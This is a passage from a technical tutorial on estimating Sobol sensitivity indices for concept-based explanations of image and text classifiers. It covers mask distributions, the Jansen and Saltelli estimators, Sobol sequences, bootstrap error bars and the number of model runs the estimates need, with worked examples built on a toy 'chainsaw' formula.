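If each mask is instead 0 or 1 with probability ½, its mean is still ½, so the terms of the decomposition are the same as before: 2m₁ − 1, 2m₂ − 1, 2m₃ − 1 and (2m₂ − 1)(2m₃ − 1). But 2m − 1 is now always −1 or 1, so its variance is 1 instead of 1/3. The product of two such factors is also −1 or 1, so the variance of the pair term rises from 1/9 to 1. The total variance is 4, and each of the four terms accounts for 0.25 of it.

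The trunk's total index is 0.25, and those of the blade and the engine are each 0.50. The interaction's share of the variance has risen from 10% to 25%, although the model is the same. The interaction term gains more because it multiplies two masks, and both now have a larger spread.

The probability of leaving a concept in matters even more. If this probability is *p*, the variance of each mask is p(1 − p), and the four terms have these variances:

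- trunk: 4p(1 − p)
- blade, and likewise engine: 16p³(1 − p)
- blade and engine together: 16p²(1 − p)²

The table compares the results for three values of *p* with those for uniform masks.

| Masks | Trunk, total index | Blade or engine, total index | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| On-off, concept stays with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
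| On-off, concept stays with probability 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| On-off, concept stays with probability 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The correct ranking of the concepts depends on the distribution of masks. When the masks nearly always keep each concept, the indices approach the squared effects of removing one concept at a time from the intact picture, divided by their sum. Those removals lower the logit by 2, 4 and 4, which gives indices of about 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. When the masks nearly always remove each concept, the trunk ranks first by a wide margin, because the blade is rarely present together with the engine it needs.

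With masks that average ½, a typical masked image loses about half of its concept content. The intact image, which the analyst wants to explain, hardly ever occurs. With on-off masks and the 25 concepts of the CRAFT experiments, only about one draw in 34 million keeps every concept.

An experiment with text suggests that this can make the scores worse. In 2021, Fel and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then scored the words in 1,000 sentences from reviews. An on-off mask kept each word in its sentence half the time. To test the scores, they deleted up to 20 words from each sentence, most important first, and tracked the model's prediction. A lower result is better because it means the prediction fell sooner.

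The total index scored 0.662, where lower is better. A signed version, which makes the index negative if removing the word raises the prediction score, scored 0.598. Both did better than the four gradient methods in the comparison, which scored between 0.682 and 0.689, but worse than removing one word at a time and recording the change, which scored 0.531. Fel and colleagues attribute the gap to the masks, which frequently removed the words that the prediction depended on.

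They then raised the share of words that stayed in. The signed version improved to 0.553 with 90% of the words kept and to 0.527 with 95%, about the same as removing single words. The chainsaw table would lead us to expect this, since masks that rarely remove anything come close to removing one thing at a time. The result supports the explanation, but it covers only one model on a simple task, and it tests words instead of concepts. Fel and colleagues tried the higher shares only with the signed version, so it is unclear how much the plain total index would have improved.

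For concepts, a reasonable precaution is to repeat the calculation with masks that leave more of the image intact. If the ranking of the concepts changes, it depends on how much of the image is missing, and the analyst should report the mask distribution with the ranking.

### One image or many

The steps so far give the indices for one image, but analysts often want a single score per concept for a whole class. Fel and colleagues write their main formula for the coefficients of all the images at once, but in their appendix they derive the indices by masking the coefficients of a single image. Xplique's importance function returns total indices for either one image or the whole set, and Fel and colleagues do not specify in the documentation how it combines the images in a set. An analyst can avoid this uncertainty by running the function on each image separately and combining the results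 by a known rule.

Different rules can give very different answers. Suppose that two concepts do not interact, and that they contribute these variances to the logit in two images:

| | Variance from concept 1 | Variance from concept 2 | Index of concept 1 | Index of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Image B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average of the indices | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
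| Pooled variances | 9.01 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Averaging the indices makes the two concepts equally important. Pooling, which adds up the variances before dividing, makes concept 1 eight times as important as concept 2. The results differ because averaging gives both images the same weight, while pooling weights each image by the variance of its logit. This variance is 10 for image A and only 0.1 for image B, so image B has little effect on the pooled result.

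Averaging suits an analyst who wants to know which concepts matter in a typical image of the class. However, it gives an image whose logit barely responds to any concept as much weight as one whose logit changes a lot. Pooling is suited to finding which concepts cause most of the variation over the whole set, but a few images with large swings can determine the result.

A third possibility is to apply the same masks to all the images, average their logits and compute the indices of that average. Opposite effects then cancel, so a concept that adds 3 to the logit in one image and subtracts 3 in another would get an index of zero, although it matters in both.

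Any single score also mixes how often a concept occurs with how much it matters when it does. A concept that occurs in one image out of ten, with an index of 0.8 there, has an average index of 0.08 and would rank below a concept with an index of 0.1 in every image. The rare concept may be the more interesting one, especially if it occurs mainly in images that the network gets wrong.

For this reason, it helps to keep each image's scores. In their 2023 comparison of concept methods, Fel and colleagues computed each concept's importance separately for every image and used the results to find clusters of images that the model classifies by a shared strategy. They drew such clusters for classes including "espresso" and "zucchini", and used them to help explain why a network wrongly assigns some images to a class. In the two-image example, this approach would put images A and B in different groups.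 The averages can't reveal this difference, because they would also be 0.50 if both concepts mattered equally in every image.

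## Estimating the indices from samples

A trained network gives the logit for one set of masks at a time, so an analyst has to estimate the averages and variances in the definitions from samples. The most direct way to estimate the first-order index is with an outer loop over values of the concept's mask and an inner loop that averages the logit over random settings of the other masks. With 1,000 values and 1,000 settings for each, this takes a million model runs for one concept and 25 million for 25 concepts. The total index requires a second double loop, in which the outer loop varies the other masks and the inner loop varies the concept's mask.

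Shortening the inner loop biases the first-order index upward, because averages over a few settings vary more than exact averages. For the blade in the chainsaw example, the exact averages have a variance of 1/3, and the logit varies around them with an average variance of 7/9. Using only 10 settings per value adds a tenth of that 7/9, or 7/90, to the variance of the averages, which raises the index from 0.30 to about 0.37. A concept whose true first-order index is zero would also appear to have a positive one.

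Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices*, describe a better version of the direct method for first-order indices. They sorted one set of runs by the input of interest, cut it into bins and took the variance of the bin averages. The same runs can be reused for every input, and the method beat four other formulas in most of their tests. But it can't estimate the total index, because it is impossible to sort runs by all the other masks at once.

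### The tables A, B and C

The standard design replaces the inner loop with pairs of runs:

1. Draw two independent tables of masks, A and B, each with N rows and r columns. Every row is a complete set of masks.
2. For each concept *i*, copy A and replace its column *i* with column *i* of B. Call the result C⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Run the upper part on the masked coefficients for every row of every table. Write f(Aⱼ) for the logit from row *j* of A.
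4. Compute V, the variance of the logits from A.

The two indices are then approximately

STᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2N·V)

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σⱼ (f(Bⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2N·V)

These are called the Jansen estimators, after Jansen (1999). The formula for the total index is older. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Šaltenis and Dzemyda, who published it in Russian in 1982. Fel and colleagues used both formulas in their work on image regions.

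Both formulas rely on the fact that the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the distribution's variance.

Rows Aⱼ and Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in mask *i*, so their logits are two independent draws with all the other masks fixed. Half their squared difference estimates the variance that mask *i* causes at that setting of the other masks. The estimate from a single pair is very rough, but averaging over all rows reduces the error and gives an estimate of E[Var(Y | m₋ᵢ)], the numerator of the total index.

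Rows Bⱼ and Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ share only mask *i*. Half the squared difference between the model's outputs on these rows estimates the variance that remains when mask *i* is fixed and everything else varies. By the law of total variance, dividing this by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of the first-order index.

In Python, with `logit` standing for step 3, the whole calculation is short:

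```python
def sobol_indices(logit, masks):       # masks: N rows, 2r columns
    r = masks.shape[1] // 2
    A, B = masks[:, :r], masks[:, r:]
    fA, fB = logit(A), logit(B)
    V = fA.var(ddof=1)                 # divides by N - 1
    first, total = [], []
    for i in range(r):
        C = A.copy()
        C[:, i] = B[:, i]
        fC = logit(C)
        total.append(((fA - fC) ** 2).mean() / (2 * V))
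        first.append(1 - ((fB - fC) ** 2).mean() / (2 * V))
    return first, total
```

Some papers build C the other way round, from B with one column taken from A. The formulas must then also swap A and B, as they do in *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026). Mixing the two conventions produces no error message, but the formula for the total index returns 1 − Sᵢ instead, which for the chainsaw is 0.70 for all three concepts. Testing the code on a function with known indices will catch this mistake.

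### An estimate from four rows

The chainsaw formula, Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃, shows what happens when N is too small. Suppose A has four rows of masks, and column 2 of B contains 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. To estimate the blade's total index, the analyst replaces the blade masks in column 2 of A with these values and recomputes the logits.

| Row of A | Logit from A | New blade mask | Logit from C⁽²⁾ | Squared difference |
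|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) | 2.20 | 0.9 | 3.64 | 2.0736 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) | 1.56 | 0.4 | 2.04 | 0.2304 |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) | 2.92 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 2.0736 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.04 | 0.7 | 2.36 | 0.1024 |

The squared differences sum to 4.48, and dividing by 2N = 8 gives 0.56. The logits from A have a mean of 2.18 and a variance of 0.952/3 ≈ 0.317. The estimate is therefore 0.56/0.317 ≈ 1.76, although the exact index is 0.40 and no total index can exceed 1.

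Most of the error comes from the denominator. The estimated numerator, 0.56, is not far from the true value of 4/9 (about 0.44), although two of the four rows supply 93% of it. The denominator is the variance, which should be 10/9, but the estimate is less than a third of that. In these four rows, the trunk's mask happens to be low where the blade and engine together contribute a lot, and high where they contribute little. The two effects partly cancel, so the logits vary less in this sample than they do overall.

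The same variance would make the first-order estimate badly wrong. Even if the squared differences between B and C gave the correct value of 7/9, the formula would return 1 − 0.778/0.317 ≈ −1.45.

All the concepts in one analysis share the same V, so an error in estimating V scales every total index by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Errors in the numerators can change the order. A poor estimate of V is therefore acceptable for ranking concepts, but not for reporting that a concept accounts for 40% of the variance.

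### Sobol sequences

Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters. For example, four random numbers between 0 and 1 fall into four different quarters of the range less than 10% of the time. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling instead uses a fixed sequence of points that spreads out as evenly as possible. The standard measure of evenness is discrepancy, which is the largest difference, across all boxes inside the space, between the share of points in a box and the share of the volume it occupies.

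The usual choice is the Sobol sequence, which Ilya Sobol' published in 1967, more than twenty years before the indices. Despite the shared name, the sequence is a list of points that can serve any calculation involving averages over many variables, and an analyst can also estimate the indices, which are shares of variance, with ordinary random numbers. In one dimension the sequence begins 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, with one number in each quarter of the range. The next four numbers are 0.375, 0.875, 0.625 and 0.125, which leaves one number in each eighth. Because the sequence fills the space in such blocks, N should be a power of 2, and SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, requires it.

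Quasi-random points help most when the logit depends mainly on a few masks or on simple combinations of them. When N quadruples, the typical error halves with random draws. With a Sobol sequence, Kucherenko and Song estimate that it falls by a factor of between two and four. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, also found that nearly all the formulas they tested came closer to the true values with quasi-random points, but they cite earlier work in which random points did better on models with important high-order interactions.

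Tables A and B must come from a single 2r-dimensional Sobol sequence, with the first r columns forming A and the last r forming B. Two ordinary r-dimensional Sobol sequences would be identical, because the sequence is deterministic. Every C⁽ⁱ⁾ would then equal both A and B, so all the total indices would come out as 0 and all the first-order indices as 1.

A milder form of this problem can remain even with 2r dimensions. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) print an example with four inputs and five rows in their guide to the software package *sensobol*. A and B are identical in their first three rows, so three of the five pairs add nothing to any total index. In their 2020 comparison, Puy and colleagues avoided such repeats by scrambling the sequence, which means randomly shuffling the digits of its numbers in a way that preserves the even coverage.

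Lo Piano and colleagues note that the columns of a Sobol sequence also become less even from left to right. A is taken from the left columns, so it covers the space better than B. This benefits the design because each C⁽ⁱ⁾ takes all but one of its columns from A.

### Other formulas for the same runs

The total index can also be estimated from products of logits instead of squared differences. The logits from A and C⁽ⁱ⁾ share every mask except mask *i*, so their covariance equals the part of the variance that does not involve mask *i*. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (Janon, Klein and colleagues, 2013) proves this identity and studies two estimators that use it. The first uses each column's own mean in the covariance and takes the variance of the logits from a single column. The second pools both columns to estimate one mean and one variance. The paper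 proves that for large samples no regular estimator based on the same pairs is more precise than the second.

For the total index, expanding the squares shows that the pooled formula has the same numerator as Jansen's and differs only in the variance in the denominator. In the four-row example, the eight logits from A and C⁽²⁾ together have a variance of 0.443, so the pooled estimate is 0.56/0.443 ≈ 1.26. This is less extreme than 1.76 but still above 1, the largest value a total index can take.

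The older formula of Homma and Saltelli computes V minus the covariance, with the mean taken only from A. In the example, this gives (0.317 − 0.329)/0.317 ≈ −0.04. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every logit. Adding 10 changes neither the exact indices nor the squared differences, but the mean of C⁽²⁾ is 0.20 higher than the mean of A, and the formula multiplies that difference by 10.

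| Formula for the total index | Estimate from the four rows | After adding 10 to every logit | Median rank correlation in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen | 1.76 | 1.76 | about 0.9 |
| Janon (pooled) | 1.26 | 1.26 | about 0.9 |
| Homma and Saltelli | −0.04 | −6.34 | about 0.35 |

The last column comes from the 2020 comparison by Puy and colleagues, who tested eight formulas in 18,432 simulations. Each simulation used a randomly assembled function with 3 to 100 inputs and allowed 10 to 1,000 runs of it. The rank correlation compares the estimated order of the inputs with the correct one, and a perfect match scores 1. A formula from the *Primer* by Saltelli and colleagues also scored about 0.35. It sometimes reversed the true ranking, and in those cases many of its estimates were below 0 or above 1.

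The reference values in this benchmark came from Jansen's formula with 2,048 rows, which may slightly favour that formula. However, a formula by Razavi and Gupta that needs a different kind of sample also scored about 0.9. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) reports that their formula performs very slightly better than Jansen's when runs are scarce and no better with larger samples. None of the test functions was a neural network, but they varied so widely that a gap between 0.9 and 0.35 is unlikely to depend on their exact form.

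The name "Saltelli" in software can be confusing, because it may refer to the A, B, C design, to the weak total formula above, or to a quite different formula for the first-order index:

Sᵢ ≈ Σⱼ f(Bⱼ)(f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(Aⱼ)) / (N·V)

By default, sensobol combines this first-order formula with Jansen's total formula. If a concept has no effect, f(C) equals f(A) in every row and the Saltelli estimate is exactly 0. Jansen's first-order formula would instead subtract a noisy number close to 1 from 1. In an analysis with 25 concepts, most first-order indices are small, so the Saltelli formula is usually the better choice.

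The factor f(B) in the first-order estimator magnifies the noise when the logits have a large mean. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, added 100 to a standard test function whose variance is about 14. The first-order estimates became much worse for the two inputs that interact, while the Jansen total estimates did not change.

Subtracting the mean logit before applying the formula remedies this and needs no extra runs. Owen tested this in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2012) on a function with a mean of 27 and a variance of about 1.4. Subtracting the exact mean made the formula more than 500 times as efficient for each of the three inputs. Owen also proposed a formula with a third base table, which was over 4,000 times as efficient for the weakest input but only 267 times for the strongest. For total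 indices, extra base tables don't seem worthwhile. Lo Piano and colleagues compared such designs on seven test functions and found that fewer tables that covered the space better gave more accurate results.

### Error bars

The formulas give a single number for each index, without an estimate of its error. The bootstrap is the way to estimate that error with the least computation, because it reuses the logits already computed. The analyst draws N row numbers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates all the indices from those rows. For each row number, the analyst must take the logits from the same row of A, B and every C⁽ⁱ⁾, because the formulas compare them row by row. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values for an index forms its 95% confidence interval. SALib, another Python library, uses 100 draws by default, and Puy and colleagues use 1,000 in their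 examples.

One of those examples has eight inputs and N = 1,024. The strongest input has a first-order index of 0.72 (interval 0.58 to 0.85) and a total index of 0.80 (interval 0.73 to 0.87). Puy and colleagues warn that overlapping intervals like these can make interactions hard to identify. A more precise check is to compute the difference between the two indices within each bootstrap draw and see whether the interval for that difference includes zero. To check a ranking, the analyst can similarly count how often one concept's index exceeds another's across the draws.

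The bootstrap can't make up for a sample that is too small, since it only resamples the rows already there. With the four rows above, one resample in 64 would contain the same row four times, and V would be zero. The bootstrap also treats rows as independent, whereas each row of a Sobol sequence is placed to fill gaps left by the others, so it tends to overstate the error of quasi-Monte Carlo estimates.

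Repeating the calculation with differently scrambled sequences avoids this problem. The analyst might use ten scrambles, average the ten estimates of each index, and divide their standard deviation by √10 to get the standard error of the average. If the ten estimates of a total index have a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error is about 0.01. This needs ten sets of runs, though each can be smaller. Rerunning the code with the same unscrambled sequence doesn't help estimate the error, because the results are identical however large the error is.

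### Negative first-order estimates

An estimate of a first-order index can be negative even though the exact index cannot. SciPy's developers attribute negative values to numerical error and advise increasing N. In the sensobol example, the third input has a first-order estimate of 0.025 with an interval from −0.005 to 0.054, so its true index could well be zero. A strongly negative estimate, such as −0.5, suggests that N is far too small or that the code has mixed up its tables.

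Both indices measure variance, which has no direction, so a negative estimate does not mean that the concept lowers the logit. The concept may still be important. Azzini and colleagues got negative first-order estimates for an input that acts only through an interaction. In SciPy's example with the same test function, that input has a first-order estimate of 0.003 and a total estimate of 0.24.

Jansen's total estimate cannot be negative, because it is a sum of squares divided by a variance. Owen points out that it is exactly zero for an input that has no effect. Rounding error aside, a positive total estimate, however small, therefore means that changing the mask changed the logit at least once.

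A first-order estimate can also exceed the total estimate for the same concept. In 100 repeated experiments with 128 rows each, Azzini and colleagues saw this happen for an input whose true first-order and total indices are equal. They proposed a pair of formulas whose first-order estimate never exceeds the total estimate, but these formulas need about twice as many runs for the same N.

An analyst who averages estimates over many images should keep the negative values. When a concept's first-order index is zero, the errors above and below zero largely cancel in the average. Replacing the negative estimates with zero makes the average positive, so the concept appears to have an effect of its own. In a chart of one image, this replacement does little harm.

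## How many model runs the estimates need

The sampling design has *r* + 2 tables of masks: A, B and one C⁽ⁱ⁾ for each concept. Each table has N rows, and each row requires one run of the upper part of the network, so estimating both indices takes N(r + 2) runs. The total index uses only the logits from A and the C tables, so estimating it alone lets the analyst skip the runs for B. That leaves N(r + 1) runs, the count given in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures and their link with Sobol sensitivity indices* (2016).

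Fel and colleagues used N = 32 in their work on image regions. With 25 concepts, the same N requires 32 × 27 = 864 runs per image to estimate both the first-order and total indices, or 832 for the total indices alone, a reduction of less than 4%.

Nearly all the runs go to the C tables, and each C table is used for only one concept. An analyst who cares about five of the 25 concepts can mask all 25 in A and B but run only five C tables. This takes 7N runs instead of 27N, and the five estimates are the same as in the full analysis.

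### The price of one run

The layer at which the network is cut determines how much computation each run takes. ResNet50 performs about four billion multiplications per image. If the analyst cuts it before its last group of convolutional blocks, the part after the cut performs roughly a fifth of them, so 864 runs take about as much computation as 165 passes through the whole network. Cutting near the input means running almost the whole network each time. If the cut is just before the final averaging step, each run takes almost no computation, but a formula gives the indices there without sampling.

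Masking image regions offers no such saving, because every masked image has to pass through the entire network. Fel and colleagues report 6.4 seconds per image for ResNet50 on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016, or about 1.6 milliseconds for each of the 3,936 runs. At this speed, 864 runs of the full network would take 1.4 seconds, and the later cut would reduce this to about 0.3 seconds. For 1,000 images, the later cut would reduce the time from 23 minutes to about 4.

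### How fast the scores settle for image regions

Fel and colleagues tested how the number of runs affects their scores for image regions. They divided each of 500 ImageNet pictures into 49 regions, ranked the regions using 10,000 runs of the classifier EfficientNet, and compared this ranking with rankings from fewer runs. They did the same for RISE, a rival method that averages random on-off masks, each weighted by the network's output.

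| Runs | Rank correlation, total Sobol index | Rank correlation, RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The table compares each method's rankings with a reference ranking from the same method, so it shows how repeatable a ranking is, not whether it is correct. The 0.97 may also overstate repeatability. If the shorter analyses used the start of the same Sobol sequence, the 10,000-run reference included every row used for the 7,000-run ranking. With 49 regions, even that reference has only about 196 rows per sampling table.

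A second experiment avoids this problem because it tests the ranking on the network itself. This time, Fel and colleagues divided each of 2,000 pictures into 121 regions, removed the regions in order of importance, and recorded how fast the output of a ResNet50 fell. A lower deletion score means a faster fall.

| Runs | N | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 492 | 4 | 0.151 |
| 984 | 8 | 0.140 |
| 1,968 | 16 | 0.123 |
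| 2,952 | 24 | 0.120 |
| 3,936 | 32 | 0.121 |

Removing regions in random order scores 0.235. Four rows per table therefore give about three quarters of the improvement of 32 rows, and 16 rows give nearly all of it. The four-row estimate for the chainsaw was much further off, but mostly because of error in the variance estimate, which doesn't affect the order of the concepts.

These results are for image regions, and there seems to be no comparable study for concepts. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's ranking on more than 100,000 images but compared it with the TCAV ranking, not with rankings from fewer model runs. *FACE* uses the same estimator for its concepts.

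Concepts could be easier or harder to rank than image regions. A dictionary of 25 concepts has fewer items to rank than a grid of 121 regions, and the upper part of a network is usually closer to additive than the whole network. But swapping "dirt" and "ski trousers" in the ranking changes the explanation, while swapping two neighbouring regions of the same object barely changes a heatmap.

### A ranking needs fewer runs than accurate values

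The two requirements can differ widely, as the chainsaw formula, Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃, shows. The total index is 0.30 for the trunk and 0.40 for the blade. With independent random masks, the standard error of the estimated numerator is 0.39/√N for the trunk and 0.81/√N for the blade. The blade's estimate is noisier because its effect depends on the engine's mask, which changes from row to row. Interactions therefore increase the number of runs needed as well as the total indices.

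The true numerators for the blade and the trunk differ by 1/9, and the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.90/√N. The analyst would correctly rank the blade above the trunk about three times in four with N = 32, and about 39 times in 40 with N = 256. Estimating the blade's index to within ±0.025 with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 rows, 13 times as many as 256, even if the analyst knew the total variance exactly.

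No number of runs can settle the order of the blade and the engine, because their exact indices are equal.

Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, measured both requirements on three models of river flow. They called the values stable when the widest 95% bootstrap interval was narrower than 0.05. They called the ranking stable when, in 95% of comparisons between bootstrap resamples, the inputs moved by less than one place on average, with influential inputs weighted more heavily. For the total index they found:

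| Model | Inputs | Runs for a stable ranking | Runs for stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyMod | 5 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| HBV | 13 | 112,500 | 450,000 |
| SWAT | 50 | 130,000 | more than 520,000 |

These counts are probably too high for the procedure described here, because Sarrazin and colleagues used a covariance formula like Homma and Saltelli's, which did much worse than Jansen's in the benchmark by Puy and colleagues. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, and so is its range, from 4-fold for HBV to 100-fold for HyMod. Sarrazin and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of inputs and the number of runs, and advise against any fixed rule for the sample size. Indices that are close together also take more runs to rank.

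A score for a whole class needs fewer runs per image, because the errors for different images partly cancel when averaged. This works only if the errors are independent, so each image should get its own scrambled sequence. If every image uses the same masks, the same sampling errors can recur in all of them.

### Dictionaries with thousands of concepts

Sparse autoencoders can produce dictionaries with far more than 25 concepts. With 16,384 concepts and N = 1,024, the full design takes 1,024 × 16,386 runs, or about 16.8 million, for a single image. It would also need a Sobol sequence with 32,768 dimensions, but SciPy's generator supports at most 21,201.

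Most of those runs would be wasted, because a concept whose coefficient is zero in the image has an index of exactly zero. If an autoencoder limits each input to 50 active concepts, only those 50 need analysing, which requires 1,024 × 52 = 53,248 runs. Skipping the other concepts involves no approximation, provided that removing a concept sets its coefficient to zero. If removal sets the coefficient to its class average instead, the mask changes the activations even when the concept is absent from the image.

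The same shortcut also saves runs with smaller dictionaries. In the ResNet50 comparison, 44% of the coefficients from non-negative matrix factorisation were zero. At that rate, about 14 of 25 concepts would be active in a typical image, and the estimates would take 512 runs at N = 32 instead of 864.

Text needs more model runs. A language model has separate activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the analysis keeps every concept that is active at one or more tokens. A long document can therefore activate thousands of concepts even if each token activates only 50.

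### Screening and grouping

When too many active concepts remain, the Morris method can first identify which ones need a C table, using relatively few model runs. It starts from random mask settings, moves one mask at a time by a fixed step, and averages the size of the resulting changes in the output. For the 50-input SWAT model, Sarrazin and colleagues needed 5,100 runs to identify the weak inputs this way, compared with 208,000 using total indices. The method doesn't estimate shares of variance, and it can't distinguish an interaction from a curved response to a single input.

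Networks allow an even cheaper test, because one backward pass gives the slope of the logit with respect to every mask at once. Let νᵢ be the average squared slope for mask *i* over random settings of all the masks. For masks uniform between 0 and 1,

STᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² Var(Y)).

For the chainsaw, this gives upper bounds of 0.36 for the trunk and 0.49 for the blade, compared with exact values of 0.30 and 0.40. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs, so 1,024 settings take about as much as 3,000 runs, however many concepts there are. If the model doesn't allow backward passes, each slope takes an extra run to estimate, which brings the total back to N(r + 1) runs.

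An upper bound on a concept's index is useful only when it is low, which shows that the concept matters little. Francom and Nachtsheim computed such bounds with 200 runs of a material strength model with ten inputs. They correctly identified two inputs that had no effect, but their bound for the strongest input was 1.6, which is uninformative because the index cannot exceed 1. Bounds will also tend to be loose for networks whose output has many small, steep steps.

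The screened-out concepts should keep their random masks in A and B so that the indices of the remaining concepts still refer to the original problem. The analyst doesn't need to run the model on the screened-out concepts' C tables.

Grouping concepts is an alternative that needs no slopes. The analyst builds C by replacing the columns of all the concepts in a group at once, and Jansen's formula estimates the group's total index, which counts every term that involves at least one member. For the blade and engine together, the total index is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70. No member can have a larger total index than its group, so if the group's index is low, every member's is too.

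Suppose a document activates 4,096 concepts. A separate C table for each concept, with N = 1,024, would take about 4.2 million runs. With 64 groups of 64 concepts, the first round takes 67,584 runs. If three groups matter, individual C tables for their 192 members add 196,608 runs, for a total of about 264,000. The analyst gets no individual scores for concepts in the other groups. Grouping saves few runs if the important concepts are scattered over many groups.

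### Replacing the network with a polynomial

A surrogate is a simple function fitted to a limited number of model runs and used in place of the model. For the material strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim fitted a surrogate to 1,000 runs, and its indices matched those from two million direct runs. The standard design gave much noisier indices with about 1,000 runs. Direct sampling became more accurate than the surrogate only after tens of thousands of runs.

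With one kind of surrogate, called polynomial chaos, the indices need no further sampling. It writes the output as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another, so each one's share of the variance follows from its squared coefficient. The decomposition of the chainsaw formula already has this form:

Y = 2 + (2m₁ − 1) + (2m₂ − 1) + (2m₃ − 1) + (2m₂ − 1)(2m₃ − 1)

A general quadratic in three masks has ten coefficients, so ten well-chosen runs would determine this one completely and give the exact indices.

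Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, applied the method to a network that inspects welds. They ran the network 1,000 times on one image, varying its brightness, rotation and tilt, and fitted a fourth-order polynomial with a relative error of 0.057. Tilt alone explained 37% of the variance, and the interaction between tilt and brightness explained another 16%.

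A polynomial of order four has only 35 coefficients with three inputs, but 23,751 with 25. A quadratic in 25 masks has a manageable 351, but it leaves out every interaction among three or more concepts. With 16,384 concepts, even a quadratic has 134 million coefficients, so fitting it would require assuming that nearly all of them are zero.

Surrogates are most useful for simulations that take hours per run. The upper part of a network often runs in a millisecond or less, so a few thousand more runs may take less time than fitting and checking a surrogate. Any surrogate an analyst does use should accurately predict the logits of masked inputs that were not used to fit it, because the indices will leave out any variance it fails to reproduce.

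### Estimates from runs that already exist

Given-data estimators work with any collection of independent random inputs and their outputs. Most of them sort the runs into bins, like the method Kucherenko and Song tested, and reuse the same runs for every input. The number of runs therefore doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a neural network's weights instead of its concepts. They studied chips that store each weight as an electrical conductance, which the hardware can set only approximately. Setting a weight more precisely takes energy, so they wanted to know which weights were worth setting more precisely. For a network with 10,696 weights that detects events in satellite images, they simulated 50,000 copies with random errors in the weights. The standard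 design with N = 50,000 would have taken about 535 million runs.

With so many inputs, noise becomes a serious problem. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the positive first-order estimates added up to 4.37, although the exact indices sum to 0.35. Portone and colleagues used the negative estimates to measure the noise, since an exact index cannot be negative, and discarded every estimate below four times that level. This left 209 of the network's 10,696 weights, and the ten largest indices added up to 0.52. They have not yet tested whether setting those 209 weights more precisely reduces the variation in the network's output as much as the indices imply. For an image classifier with 174,128 weights, they used 750,000 samples and kept 1,205 weights.

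*Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening Using Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2026) replaces the bins with pairs of runs that have similar values of the input. Its test of whether an index is zero needs no bootstrap.

The main drawback is losing the total index, which given-data methods can estimate only with far more samples, as Portone and colleagues note. Without it, a screen based on first-order indices can discard a concept that acts only through interactions. In the image classifier, the retained indices summed to only 0.28, so most of the variance probably came from interactions or from effects too small to detect.

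Applying such an estimator to the concept coefficients of ordinary photographs, without masks, would make the blade's index include some of the engine's effect, because blades and engines tend to appear together in photographs.

### A stopping rule

A common approach is to add runs until the indices stop changing. *Gaussian Processes enabled model calibration in the context of deep geological disposal* (2024) added 128 samples at a time and stopped at 16,384, when the largest changes were 0.0093 for the first-order indices and 0.0071 for the total indices. But the last step added less than 1% to the sample, so the estimates could hardly have changed even if they were still wrong. Sarrazin and colleagues add that two samples can agree by chance, and recommend checking the bootstrap intervals as well.

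Doubling N at each step is a stronger test and costs nothing extra, because a Sobol sequence can continue from where it stopped and all the earlier runs remain usable. For concepts, the following procedure is reasonable:

1. Drop the concepts whose coefficient is zero in the image, and decide whether the aim is to name the leading concepts or to report their shares of the variance.
2. Start with N = 64 and a scrambled Sobol sequence. Compute the total indices and 1,000 bootstrap resamples.
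3. Double N and repeat.
4. To name the leading concepts, for example the top five, stop when the same five lead in at least 95% of the resamples at two successive sizes.
5. To report shares, stop when every 95% interval is narrower than 0.05 at two successive sizes.

The check at two successive sizes guards against intervals that are too narrow, which the bootstrap can produce when the sample is small. The analyst should also set a maximum in advance, such as N = 1,024, which takes 27,648 model runs for 25 concepts. If the fifth and sixth concepts still swap ranks at the maximum, their indices are probably almost equal, and the analyst should report them as tied.

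## What the indices show about interactions between concepts

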